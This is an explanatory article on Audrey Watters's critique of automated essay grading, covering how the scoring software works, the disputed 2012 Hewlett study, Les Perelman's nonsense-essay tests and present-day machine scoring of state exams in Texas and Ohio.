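# Audrey Watters on robot essay graders and automated writing assessment

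## Who Audrey Watters is and how essay-scoring software works

Automated essay scoring uses software to predict the score a human would give an essay. Critics and journalists often call the programs robot graders, or robo-graders. In April 2012 Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist at the competition website Kaggle, reported that programs from nine developers scored school essays about as people did. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which had paid for the study, announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release that Jay P. Greene's Blog reproduced in *Robot Essay Grading* (2012). Audrey Watters, a former writing teacher who writes about the history of education technology, answered within days with a long post on her website, Hack Education, titled "Tossing Sabots into the Automated Essay Grading Machine".

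According to a popular legend, the word "sabotage" comes from workers who threw their sabots, or wooden shoes, into the machines that threatened their jobs. Etymologists doubt the story, but it fit Watters's view that the dispute over essay-scoring software was as much about labour as about measurement.

She makes three main criticisms in that post and later. She argues that it proves little when software matches the scores of people whom testing companies hire to grade exams, because those people already follow rigid rules. She also argues that students who know a machine will grade them write for the machine, and that the appeal of automated grading lies much more in cost and scale than in teaching.

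### Watters' work and her texts on essay grading

Watters writes in *Disclosures* that she taught at university for almost ten years and belonged to the graduate teachers' union during that time. The courses on her CV include college composition at the University of Oregon between 2001 and 2003, as well as film, women's studies and comparative literature. She took a master's degree in folklore in 2000 and left a doctorate in comparative literature unfinished in 2007. This training shows in her fullest talk on robot graders, which begins with Karel Čapek's play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the source of the word "robot", and the Czech word for serf labour behind it.

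She ran Hack Education from 2010 to 2022, refusing advertising and sponsorship and living mainly on speaking fees. Her book, *Teaching Machines* (2021), is a history of mechanical devices for individual instruction before the digital computer. It covers the psychologist Sidney Pressey, who called for "an industrial revolution in education" in 1933. In 2023 she started a newsletter, Second Breakfast, planning to write about grief, ageing and health. She has since returned to education technology and AI in the newsletter, and was still publishing it in November 2026.

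Most of the argument about essay grading is in five texts from 2012 to 2014. "Tossing Sabots" was online by 17 April 2012, when Quillen (2012), in *Man vs. Machine vs. Five-Paragraph Essay*, recommended it to Education Week readers as a long look at automated grading and the wider mechanisation of schooling. The account of its argument here relies on other writers' quotations from the post.

The longest of these is probably the passage in Feldstein (2012), *What Is Machine Learning Good For*, published on 6 May. Michael Feldstein, who writes about education technology on the blog e-Literate, introduced it only as the crux of a piece from "a few weeks ago", and Watters had published two pieces that fit. The passage likely comes from "Sabots", though Feldstein never confirms this. It starts from a remark by Shermis that business and engineering schools are not looking for creative writers,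 and Watters replies, "Why are nuance and originality just the purview of the creative writing department?" She then asks what kind of essay earns high marks on the SAT, the American college entrance test, whether adults ever need to write that way, and "whose bottom line" the savings serve. When Watters summed up "Sabots" at the end of the year, she named much the same worries about labour, gaming the system, and what teachers ask students to write. Her other April piece opens on a different subject, which Feldstein's passage does not address.

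That other piece is "Scaling College Composition", which Watters published on 22 April 2012 at the news site Inside Higher Ed. She opened it by discussing the Hewlett study alongside the launch of Coursera, a Stanford spin-off that promised a full catalogue of online courses, many of them in the humanities. Such courses came to be called massive open online courses (MOOCs), and a single one could enrol thousands of students, whose essays a person or a machine would have to grade. Watters observed that the technology industry typically means "more tech" when it talks about "scaling".

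Coursera first handled essay grading by having students grade one another. Watters wrote on Hack Education (27 August 2012) that she had used peer review in her own classes and liked the idea. But she also collected complaints from students in a Coursera literature course with several thousand active participants. Some got two-word comments, some got abuse, and one was accused of plagiarising their own blog. She concluded that the decision to do without robot graders, which had drawn her to Coursera, "may be one of its great weaknesses". The post is relevant to her later views because it shows that she did not think every human reader was better than every machine.

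In December 2012 she reviewed the year in automation and AI for Inside Higher Ed, as part of an annual series on trends. She noted that the founders of all three big American MOOC providers came from university AI laboratories, and she restated her objection to the Hewlett study "as someone who taught writing for a number of years". She made her most developed statement on 10 May 2014 at Berkeley City College, in the opening talk of an event on outsourcing and the growing use of adjuncts (teachers on short, insecure contracts). She posted the text on Hack Education as *Robots and Education Labor*.

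### How a program arrives at a score

Watters and the people who build essay-scoring software largely agree on how it works but disagree about what follows from that. Robots "don't 'read' the way we do", she told the Berkeley audience. They measure things like word length, sentence length and punctuation, and award a grade based on the scores that similar essays have received. Elijah Mayfield, who developed an open-source scoring program called LightSIDE at Carnegie Mellon University, included the belief that such programs read essays in a list of myths he wrote for e-Literate.

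First, someone sets a question and writes a rubric, the rules for assigning each score. Students write essays, and human scorers grade a sample of them by the rubric. Justin Reich, an education researcher who explained the technology in Education Week's *Part I* (2012), stressed that the software puts few limits on this stage. The question can be dull or profound and the rubric crude or subtle, though he made an exception for poetry and some other creative writing.

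Developers call the graded sample the training set, and it has to be large. WGBH's *Computers Grade Essays Fast But Not Always Well* (2012) put its size at thousands of essays. Feldstein asked Mayfield whether one teacher could grade enough essays, and came away convinced that it would take a very long time. This is one reason the method came to be used mainly in mass testing, where many students answer the same question.

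Next the program turns each essay into a list of numbers called features, each of which measures a property of the text. Vik Paruchuri, a programmer, came third with a partner in the Hewlett competition and then built the essay grader of the MOOC provider edX. His *On the automated scoring of essays and the lessons learned* (2013) gives some simple features, such as the number of sentences, the average word length, and whether a given phrase occurs (1 if it does, 0 if not). Martin O'Leary, a glacier scientist who also competed, found that the number of commas was "a very strong predictor of score", according to EdSurge's *OK, Computer, Grade This* (2012). For another feature, which Reich describes, the program strips words to their stems, so that "shooter", "shooting" and "shoot" count as one word, and then counts how often each pair of stems appears side by side. A commercial program might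 combine hundreds of such measures.

In the Hewlett study, the developers received the essays as plain text without paragraph breaks, so no program could take paragraphing into account. The programs' predictions were still close to the human scores.

Les Perelman directed a student writing programme at MIT and became the best-known critic of the technology. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, he calls features "numerical proxies", meaning countable things that stand in for qualities that can't be counted. For example, a program can count commas as a proxy for command of syntax, because writers who handle long sentences well tend to use more of them.

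The last piece is a statistical model that links features to scores. It is easiest to see with one feature and invented numbers. Say that scorers gave a 2 to an essay of 100 words, a 3 to one of 200 and a 4 to one of 300. The rule "1 point, plus 0.01 for every word" reproduces all three scores, and it gives a new essay of 250 words a 3.5. Real scores never line up so neatly, and real programs use many features at once. A common method, linear regression, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

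predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here the x's are an essay's features, b₀ is a starting value that is the same for every essay, and the other b's are the features' weights. The program picks the b's that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and human scores in the training set. Paruchuri also mentions random forests, which replace the weighted sum with the combined predictions of many branching sets of yes-or-no questions about the features.

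The table works through two essays on a scale of 1 to 6. All the weights and essays in it are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Essay A | Points for A | Essay B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −1.0 | | −1.0 |
| Number of words | 0.006 | 350 | 2.1 | 200 | 1.2 |
| Number of commas | 0.05 | 14 | 0.7 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Average word length, in letters | 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
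| Predicted score | | | 4.0 | | 2.6 |

After rounding, essay A gets a 4 and essay B a 3. If the writer of essay B lengthens it to 350 words and 12 commas without changing the average word length, the predicted score rises to 3.8, which rounds to 4, regardless of what the extra 150 words mean. Shuffling the sentences of essay A would not change its score. A program with hundreds of features, some of them sensitive to vocabulary and word order, is harder to manipulate than this simplified example, but it uses the same kind of arithmetic. Perelman later exploited this kind of scoring with a generator of nonsense essays.

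The weights reflect only correlations in the training set. WGBH explained that if the scorers gave high marks to essays with long sentences, the program will tend to do so too. Perelman, quoted in The New Atlantis, compared this to noticing that many clever professors wear tweed jackets and putting one on to become clever. His comparison is fair as a point about how writing works, but weaker as an objection to the software's accuracy. Predictions can be accurate without being based on causes, just as a tweed jacket may help an onlooker guess who the professors are.

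Reich writes that essay-scoring programs "don't score essays, they predict how humans would have scored an essay." Shermis's phrase for this was "faithfully replicate." A 4 from a program therefore means that human scorers like those in its training set would probably have given the essay a 4. The program may well be more consistent than any one of them, since it always gives the same essay the same score, but its scores reflect no standard of good writing apart from theirs.

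### From Project Essay Grade to e-rater

The idea of scoring essays with software was nearly half a century old when Watters wrote about it. Ellis Page proposed it in 1966 and, by Paruchuri's account, needed only two years to produce a working program, which he called Project Essay Grade. The testing company Measurement Inc. later bought it and continued developing it. In the 1990s and 2000s, Pearson, CTB/McGraw-Hill and the Educational Testing Service (ETS) built their own programs. Some were used for practice in classrooms. In high-stakes exams, the software usually served as a "second reader", as on the GMAT, the entrance test for business schools. A person and the program each scored the essay, and if their scores differed too much, another person decided the result. A person still read every essay, but a finding that software matched human scorers raised the question of whether that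 was necessary.

The ETS program, e-rater, drew the most criticism. Perelman's description of it, which The New Atlantis also quoted, is based partly on what ETS disclosed about how it works. E-rater measures organisation partly by counting "discourse units", such as a thesis, a main statement or supporting sentences. It measures word complexity partly by average word length. It also compares an essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays that got top scores, and it directly rewards length. Perelman complained that all of these measures reward quantity or conformity. By his reading, a writer could put the discourse units in any order and get the same score. He also tested an ETS grading program that marks errors. He told WGBH that 11 of the 12 errors it flagged in one essay were not errors, and that it missed comma mistakes he had planted. Because this was a single essay picked by an opponent,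 it is weak evidence of the usual error rate.

The ETS software could grade 16,000 essays in 20 seconds, according to LAist's *Robots stole my job! Essay grading edition*, and Watters repeated the figure at Berkeley in her argument about labour. Education Week (2012) listed both ETS and Measurement Inc., the owner of Page's old program, among the nine developers that took part in the Hewlett study.

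## Whether the software really matched human graders

The claim that software scored essays as well as people came from a study of nine developers' existing programs. A public contest with $100,000 in prizes ran at the same time with the same backers, and Watters conflates the two in her summaries.

### The contest and the study

The Hewlett Foundation announced the contest, the Automated Student Assessment Prize, in January 2012. It wanted states to put more writing in their tests. Education Next's *Hewlett Assessment Competition Comes at Critical Time* quoted the organisers' press release on the high cost and slow turnaround of scoring essays by hand. In *Second $100k Hewlett Prize Takes on Short Answer Challenge*, Tom Vander Ark (2012) wrote that the cost and delay had led many states to settle for multiple-choice questions. Vander Ark co-directed the contest and the study as head of a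 consulting firm and was also a partner in an investment firm, Learn Capital. The organisers saw a large market, since 45 states were overhauling their testing standards at the time.

Anyone could enter the contest on Kaggle, where a public leaderboard ranked the entries until it closed on 30 April. *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced* (Quillen, 2012) reported the result on 9 May. Three teams shared the prize money, and $60,000 of it went to Jason Tigg, a British particle physicist, Stefan Henß of Germany and Momchil Georgiev of the United States. None of the 11 people on the winning teams had a background in education.

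Watters told a Berkeley audience in 2014 that the foundation had offered the bounty for "an algorithm that would grade as well as humans", and that someone had claimed it. But according to the press release on Jay P. Greene's Blog, the money would go to "the best performers", so the winners only had to beat the other entrants.

A second round that summer, with another $100,000, covered short answers. *Contrasting State-of-the-Art in the Machine Scoring of Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2015) counts 25,683 answers to ten questions from three states. EdSurge's *Hewlett Foundation announces winners of Short Answer Scoring Competition* (2012) gives their average length as 50 words. First prize went to Luis Tandalla of New Orleans, who had taken up data science a year earlier through an online course. This time the organisers conceded in their October press release that the software was "not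 yet able to achieve the same scores as human graders." Publishing this failure counts somewhat in their favour.

Shermis and Hamner presented their study on 16 April, two weeks before the essay contest closed. It covered nine developers, and the commercial ones held more than 97% of the market, according to the press release. Perelman (2024), a hostile critic, gives the fullest account of the design in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, a reprint of a 2013 paper. Six states supplied 22,029 essays that people had already scored, in eight sets, each answering a different question. The developers trained their programs on 60% of the essays. The results came from a test portion of 4,343 essays, with 304 to 601 in each set.

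### How close the scores were

Shermis and Hamner reported that the programs reproduced the average human score well. The National Education Policy Center's *Should Computers Grade Essays?* quotes a response in which Todd Farley, a former test scorer, stressed how modest the study's findings were. Matching an average is a weak test because a program can do it without matching any individual score. For example, if people give four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a program gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the averages are identical.

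Quadratic weighted kappa is a stricter measure, because it compares the scores essay by essay and penalises large misses more than small ones. With h for the human scores, m for the machine scores and n for the number of essays, it is

κ = 1 − D₁ / D₂

D₁ = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − mᵢ)²

D₂ = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (hᵢ − mⱼ)²

D₁ is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same essay. D₂ is the average squared difference when every human score is paired with every machine score, which is the average expected by chance. Suppose people score four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a program scores them 1, 2, 3 and 3. The scores differ on only one essay, by one point, so D₁ is 1/4. The squared differences for the 16 possible pairings add up to 32, so D₂ is 2. Kappa is therefore 1 − (1/4)/2 = 0.875. The program with the reversed scores would get −1.

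The table gives the study's kappas as Perelman summarises them. The "two people" column compares the two human scorers with each other. The last column compares the median program with the official score, which the states calculated in different ways.

| Set | Kind of answer | Official score | Two people | Median program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essay | Sum of two scores | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, ideas and style | Essay | First scorer's score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
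| 2, grammar and spelling | Essay | First scorer's score | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Paragraph on a text | Higher of two scores | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Paragraph on a text | Higher of two scores | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Paragraph on a text | Higher of two scores | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Paragraph on a text | Higher of two scores | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | Paragraph | Sum of two scores | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Essay | Sum of two scores | 0.61 | 0.68 |

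The median program does better than the human graders in five of the nine rows, which is roughly what the publicity reported. Perelman's main objection is that the last two columns measure different things, because the human graders had to match each other while the programs had to match an official score.

He compares this to two applicants for a scoring job. The employer checks the first against one existing scorer. The second learns in advance that the employer will check him against the higher of two scores, so he rounds up when unsure and gets the job. The programs were in the second applicant's position in sets 3 to 6, because they trained on official scores that were always the higher of the two human scores. In set 5, the two human scorers averaged 2.31 and 2.35, the official score averaged 2.51, and the programs' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54. Even with this advantage, the median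 program fell short of the human pair in sets 3 and 4.

Perelman says less about sets 1, 7 and 8, where the official score was the sum of two scorers' marks and the median program did better than the human graders each time. These comparisons are uneven too, because two scorers' errors partly cancel out when their scores are added, which makes the sum easier to match than either score alone. If two scorers correlate with each other at r, a third scorer of the same quality would correlate with their sum at r√(2/(1 + r)). With the study's correlations, that gives 0.78, 0.78 and 0.68 for sets 1, 7 and 8, while the median program reached 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. So the typical program did about as well on these sets as one more trained person would have, and its apparent lead over people mostly disappears.

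People and programs had the same target, the first scorer's score, only in set 2. There the second human scorer beat every program. For ideas and style, the human kappa was 0.80, and the programs ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. For grammar and spelling, the two people gave exactly the same score 73% of the time, while the programs matched the first scorer 55% to 69% of the time. Perelman considers this the best evidence in the study, and he is probably right, though it comes from one question in one state.

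He is less convincing when he counts exact matches across all the sets. People beat the best program on six of the nine scores by that measure. But in set 1 each person chose a score from 1 to 6, while the programs had to predict a total from 2 to 12, so an exact match was much harder for the programs.

He also points out that nine programs, nine scores and five measures make 405 comparisons, so some programs would look good by luck. This is a fair warning about any single program's best result, but it matters less for the medians.

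Other people close to the testing industry also thought the publicity went too far. Jon Cohen, who directed the assessment programme at the American Institutes for Research, one of the nine developers, told Quillen (2012), in *Study Supports Essay-Grading Technology*, that the claims "wander a bit too far from the shores of our data". *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a critical paper on plans for Australia's national school tests, cites a 2016 analysis by Bennett and Zhang as refuting the claim that the programs were as reliable as people. Bennett held a research chair at ETS, whose own program was in the study.

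### Paragraphs, essays and word counts

Much of the study may also not have concerned essays at all. The answers in sets 3 to 7 averaged between 99 and 173 words, well under a typed page, and the rubric for sets 3 to 6 rewarded only understanding of a text. One question asked what obstacles builders faced in letting airships dock at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed acceptable answers, such as flammable gases and violent winds. Perelman, who took his only programming class in 1967, thought he could write a program that scored these answers well by counting key phrases. Jaison Morgan, the study's other co-director, told him that the team had spent three months asking every state for long essays, and that the states called these short pieces essays. That explains why the sample included them, but good results on these questions are still poor evidence that the software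 can grade longer writing.

The New Atlantis quotes Perelman's best-known charge, that the programs matched human graders "primarily by simply counting words". The charge also appears in the title of his 2014 paper, "When 'the state of the art' is counting words", listed in the bibliography of *Interview with Les Perelman*. He grants that people also tend to give longer essays higher marks when students write under time limits, but he argues that the programs rely on length more than people do.

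A regression analysis could have shown how far word count explained each program's scores. In March 2013 Shermis told Inside Higher Ed that he had not done one. He had agreed not to as a condition of testing the large vendors' software, including McGraw-Hill's and Pearson's. Perelman later wrote that Shermis had admitted to running no statistical tests of any kind, which goes further than the news report. Still, the vendors had ruled out an obvious check on their own products, and Perelman notes that the original paper did not mention the restriction.

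Shermis answered that Perelman's criticisms were mostly unsound and that the critics were "a little bit short" on research. He said anyone competent could take his work further, and some of the data was already online. He seems not to have given the newspaper a detailed answer to the more serious charge, that the targets were unequal.

Some later evidence fits the idea that software can score essays well using crude measures. David Boulanger of Athabasca University built a simple scoring program on five basic features and found that it compared very well with leading systems. The failure on short answers also fits, since a 50-word answer leaves little to count. But that failure may also have come from the difficulty of judging whether an answer is right, and neither result shows how much the nine programs relied on length.

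At least one large customer had already lowered its expectations. Smarter Balanced, a group of 24 states writing new tests together, planned in 2010 to have machines score all the writing. By March 2013 it intended to have people score 40% of the writing section. "The technology hasn't moved ahead as fast as we thought," one of its directors, Jacqueline King, told Inside Higher Ed.

### Who the human graders were

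Unlike Perelman, Watters mostly did not challenge the figures. In "Tossing Sabots" she granted that, according to the study, a program's grade "approximates that of a human", in a passage that Reich (2012) quotes in *Grading Automated Essay Scoring Programs*. In her Berkeley talk on Hack Education, she asked what sort of human the programs had matched.

The human graders were not the students' teachers, Watters argued. Testing companies hire people to score exams, often through Craigslist, and some of the jobs are advertised as work from home. The scorers do not know the students. They are given a fairly strict rubric, which computers "follow with more precision", and their employers discourage them from rewarding creative expression. Watters quoted Alex Reid, a writing professor, who wrote that if computers can read like people, "it's because we have trained people to read ..." She argued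 that if a program can do this job as well as a person, it is because the job was already mechanical.

Watters's evidence about the scoring job is Farley's memoir of the testing industry, where he worked from October 1994 to March 2008. Farley calls the scoring rules "alternately ambiguous, arbitrary, superficial, and bizarre". He describes his colleagues as temporary employees, most of them "people who can't get jobs elsewhere." He writes that a teacher with 30 students may be able to use a rubric that separates "complete" from "partial" understanding, but that 10 or 20 scorers will each have their own idea of what the words mean. He mentions projects with 60,000 answers. Twenty scorers sharing that load would have to read 3,000 each, which can't leave much time for any one answer.

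This is one man's account, and he left the industry four years before the study. Watters gives no evidence that he or anyone like him scored the essays from the six states. His long career makes him a good source on how scoring worked on his own projects, but his account is weak evidence of what most scorers in the country were like.

Farley's account also fits Reid's line less well than Watters suggests. Reid describes scorers who have learned to apply rules like machines, while Farley describes scorers who can't agree on what the rules mean. The study's figures are closer to Farley's account. Two people agreed on an answer's score 59% of the time in set 5, where the scale ran only from 0 to 4, and 76% of the time in set 4. Both rates are far better than chance, but a computer would be more consistent. If the scorers were as erratic as Farley says, there is a simpler reason to be unimpressed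 by software that matches them, which is that their scores are a poor standard.

Vander Ark maintained that the bar was high. *Prize Means More Writing, Deeper Learning for American Students* (2012), on his website Getting Smart, praised the winning programs' "remarkable accuracy compared to expert graders." The organisers' press release, published there as *Hewlett Foundation Announces Winners of Essay Scoring Technology Competition*, described the human scorers as educators and "trained experts". Earlier, HuffPost's *How Intelligent Scoring Will Create an Intelligent System* had promoted the contest, promising that it "will demonstrate" that software was as good as expert graders on most traits.

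Watters and Vander Ark may have been describing the same people, since a company can train a temporary worker to use a rubric and call that worker a trained expert. Neither gave the qualifications of the people who scored these particular essays, so it remains unclear who they were.

Vander Ark could have defended the comparison better by pointing out that the contest was about state tests. The software would take over the work of test scorers there, so they were the right people to compare it with, whatever their qualifications. Watters's objection is much stronger against anyone who uses the result to justify machine grading in a classroom, where the software would replace a teacher. Shermis made the same distinction, telling Quillen that an administrator might decide to "throw it all to the computer", but "that's not what we would ever ..."

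## What grading by machine does to student writing

Watters's second criticism would apply even to software that matched human scorers perfectly. She was responding to Shermis, who conceded to Inside Higher Ed in 2012 that essay-scoring programs could not yet recognise creativity as people do. But he said that business and engineering schools wanted "people who can communicate ideas", and that the technology was best at judging that. Watters replied, in the passage that Feldstein quotes, "Why do we think creativity is opposed to communication? Is writing then just regurgitation?" She wanted assignments about real issues, written for real communities of readers. She feared that schools would teach one kind of writing because it was cheap to test, and that colleges and employers would then find that students still couldn't write.

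Shermis has a point that Watters passes over. An engineer's report needs clear sentences more than surprising ones, and a school can reasonably test for clarity. But his defence works only if the software can tell whether a student has communicated an idea.

In her 2014 talk at Berkeley, published on Hack Education, Watters focused more on audience. She asked what it means to tell students that "we're actually not going to read their papers", and what happens when they write to appease a robot grader instead of a person. David Bloome, president of the National Council of Teachers of English, had raised a similar worry in *Essay Grading Goes Digital* (Manzo, 2003), saying that the audience for students' writing might become as artificial as the medium.

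Watters is right only if the software rewards proxies for good writing, students learn to supply those proxies, and their writing suffers as a result. There is strong evidence that older programs rewarded proxies and fair evidence that some students learned to supply them, but only weak evidence on whether their writing got worse.

### Nonsense that scored well

Ellis Page, who proposed the technology, distinguished between qualities and their proxies in 1966. He called a quality such as apt word choice a "trin", and a countable stand-in, such as the share of uncommon words, a "prox". Perelman illustrates the gap with a private library. Full bookshelves usually mean that the owner is well read, but they may hold books that an interior decorator bought by the foot.

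Perelman had fooled scoring programs before, but their defenders replied that students could not do what an expert writer could. So he decided to test the programs with something less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, met once a week for four weeks and built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. The user types one to three words, and BABEL returns about 500 words of nonsense in long sentences full of rare words.

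Given the word "privacy", Les Perelman's BABEL Generator, a program that writes nonsense essays, produced sentences like "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." NEPC's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, a post by the English teacher Peter Greene, reports that a commercial grading product gave the essay 5.4 out of 6. The product was evidently My Access, and Greene's blog Curmudgucation (2014) adds that it gave the essay strong marks for "focus and meaning". Perelman also reports high scores from e-rater, LightSIDE and the grader built for edX. Pearson refused to let him try its grader.

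Perelman's most detailed results are for e-rater. A practice website for the GRE, the American graduate school entrance test, let people pay to have e-rater score their essays. Perelman submitted BABEL essays there, making some longer by mixing the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords. *BABEL Generator* lists 38 scores with word counts, and none is below 4. The table below sorts them by length.

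| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–858 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 896–998 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

None of the essays meant anything, so length is the obvious explanation for most of the difference. E-rater's automatic comments praised essays like these for "connecting ideas logically". The program gave top marks to essays that had no idea to communicate, which directly answers Shermis.

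A candidate could not necessarily have got a 6 this way on the real GRE, where e-rater was only the second reader. The program supplied half the final score, as Perelman complains, but only when its score was close to a human reader's.

Shermis himself ran Lincoln's Gettysburg Address through several programs, and it got 2s and 3s on a scale of 1 to 6. "We were actually very shocked," he said in a radio report carried by Wyoming Public Media (2012). The speech is only 271 words long and answers no exam question, so it's weaker evidence than BABEL.

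### The testing company's reply

ETS built a detector for BABEL essays. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 real exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version scored them somewhat lower, but the researchers wrote that its scores were "still much higher than deserved".

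Their explanation is that e-rater, which used a weighted sum of features, gave credit for each feature separately and did not check whether a real student would produce that combination. BABEL's words were so rare that its scores on one vocabulary measure did not overlap with those of students' essays, and e-rater counted this as sophistication.

The detector used the same features to separate the two kinds of essay, and it sorted all 41,260 essays in a test set correctly. The researchers then ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged 90 of them, according to the results table. (The abstract gives 76, the figure for one of the five exam tasks.) Human scorers had given all but one of the 90 the lowest score or no valid score. In a real exam, a flagged essay would go to a person.

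Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can, however, pad their essays and memorise rare words, and he thought a detector tuned to BABEL would almost certainly miss that. He also pointed out that, in ETS's own figures, even the newer e-rater gave almost all the nonsense essays a 5 on a task that asked candidates to compare two sources.

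He is right about the detector. But if no student would write a BABEL essay, as he argues, its score is weak evidence of what a student could gain with a few tricks. In an earlier ETS experiment closer to that situation, which Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the e-rater scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. That's true, but it's about as many as a candidate could work in from a memorised list. Rare words alone probably gained most students very little.

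Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general test for nonsense, which measured how closely the words in an essay were related in meaning. It separated BABEL's essays from students' essays almost completely on an opinion task, but much less well on the task with two sources. They described a familiar pattern in which someone finds a way to trick the grader and the developers then block it.

### What students learned to do

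Some students found tricks without Perelman's help. Pat Thornton taught English to more than 180 seventh and eighth graders in Irvine, California, and used Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater. Her pupils soon noticed that predictable words and phrases earned good marks whatever the quality of the work, and they called using them "schmoozing".

Thornton still read some of the work herself, and the pupils knew it. "They can fool the computer, but they can't fool the teacher as easily," she told Manzo. Her experience supports Watters's point that children quickly adapt to a machine, but it also suggests that having a human reader limits how much they adapt.

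Students in Utah used these tricks on a state exam. National Public Radio reported in 2018 that students there had scored well by writing one good paragraph and copying it four times (quoted in Ravitch, 2018, *robo grading student essays is garbage*). By then the state had changed its scoring software. According to Jordan School District's *Changes to the SAGE Writing Assessment Scoring Engine 2017-2018*, the software now flagged any response in which at least 70% of the text was repetition, or in which 70% came straight from the reading passages. The state probably added these rules because students were using such tricks, though a student could still copy 60% of a response without being flagged under them.

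The GRE may be an example on a larger scale. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China 0.6 of a standard deviation higher than human scorers did. They suggested that this might be because some coaching schools taught candidates to memorise long passages. Human scorers could recognise a memorised passage as slightly off the topic, while e-rater detected only correct, well-organised prose.

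Perelman, who reports the finding, offers another explanation, which is that software catches some errors much better than others. Criterion correctly identified only about 40% of errors with "a" and "the", so a program like it may have overlooked many mistakes by Mandarin speakers. It was good at spotting non-standard verb forms, and e-rater scored African American candidates lower than human graders did. If he is right, part of the gap reflects bias in what the software can detect rather than coaching.

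Students learn to please human scorers too. Perelman cites a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College, described in 1983, in which paragraph after paragraph used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in that order. He tells the story because the human readers recognized the formula. But those students had prepared for human readers, which suggests that formulaic writing comes at least partly from mass testing itself.

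### Whether their writing got worse

A fair test of whether machine grading harms student writing would randomly assign some students to write for a machine and others to write for a person. After a term or a year, all of them would write something new, and readers who didn't know which group each student came from would judge it. Watters cites no experiment of this kind in the Berkeley talk, where she makes her whole argument through questions. Perelman predicts that if machines score important exams, teachers will have to drill students in word lists and inflated prose.

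One secondhand report, however, describes a benefit. Andrew Klobucar of the New Jersey Institute of Technology said that students who used e-rater wrote nearly three times as many words while revising as students who did not, and that their writing improved. Alan Jacobs asked in The New Atlantis by what measure it had improved. If the measure was e-rater's own scores, the result would show only that students had learned what earns a high e-rater score. Jacobs feared that schools were close to redefining good writing as "writing that our algorithms can recognize."

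The machine's effect would also be hard to separate from the exam's, since Watters herself says human test scorers aren't supposed to reward creativity either. An unsigned comment under Jacobs's article is very likely hers, since its writer mentions working on a book about teaching machines. The commenter accepts that a robot may do the test scorers' job better but doesn't conclude that robots should replace them, and asks why anyone wants students to write for a narrow rubric at all. On that view, the software mostly entrenches a kind of writing that exams already demanded. This is more plausible than the claim that machines ruined student writing, but it makes the robot a smaller part of the problem.

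### Graders in use today

Machine scoring has spread widely since 2012. A survey by the news site Motherboard, reposted in Big Education Ape's *Flawed Algorithms Are Grading Millions of Students’ Essays* (2019), found that at least 21 states used it in standardised tests, as either the main or the second grader. Ohio switched to machine scoring for all its state tests in spring 2018, according to the Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring FAQs*. The department says the state's contractor, Cambium, trains the scoring program on 2,000 answers that two people have scored, with a third settling any disagreement.

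Texas followed in December 2023 with its state exam, known as STAAR. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that a program scores every written answer in English first. People then score at least 25% of the answers, and the human score counts where the two differ. The program also sends people answers that it can't score with confidence and odd ones, such as those that repeat themselves, copy the reading passage or use words that did not appear in the training essays. People score all the answers in Spanish.

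This last rule partly addresses Watters's concern about creativity, because an essay with an unusual vocabulary goes to a human reader instead of automatically getting a low mark. But an essay that makes an original argument in ordinary words may never be read by a human.

In May 2026 the agency told The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* that its software is not AI "such as ChatGPT". The software learns to predict human scores from about 3,000 scored essays, much as the programs in the Hewlett study did, but its model may be far more advanced. In a 2022 press release, Cambium Assessment, which also handles support for the Texas tests, said that it already used neural networks in live scoring, including transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. It did not say in which states. A transformer processes words in sequence, without a hand-picked list of features, so adding commas alone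 is unlikely to raise a score. It could still learn to reward length or stock phrases if those were common in the essays that people scored highly.

The Texas Education Agency's own check of the spring 2024 tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found the combined scoring by software and people accurate and fair. The software did badly on the answers it had marked as doubtful, which is a reason to have people score those.

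Many school districts are less satisfied, and Menchaca (2026) reported on their appeals for the Texas Tribune in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. Schools made 64,489 requests in spring 2026, up from 2,758 two years earlier, according to Tribune figures relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). Human rescorers raised more than 13,300 scores, about a fifth of the number of requests.

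Computers had given 58% of the original scores that were raised, and people had given the other 42%. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that computers score roughly three-quarters of all the written answers, so their share of the corrections is smaller than their share of the work. The comparison is rough, because people score the hardest answers and districts choose which ones to challenge. The figures show that both the program and human scorers often give scores that another person would raise, but not that the program is harsher.

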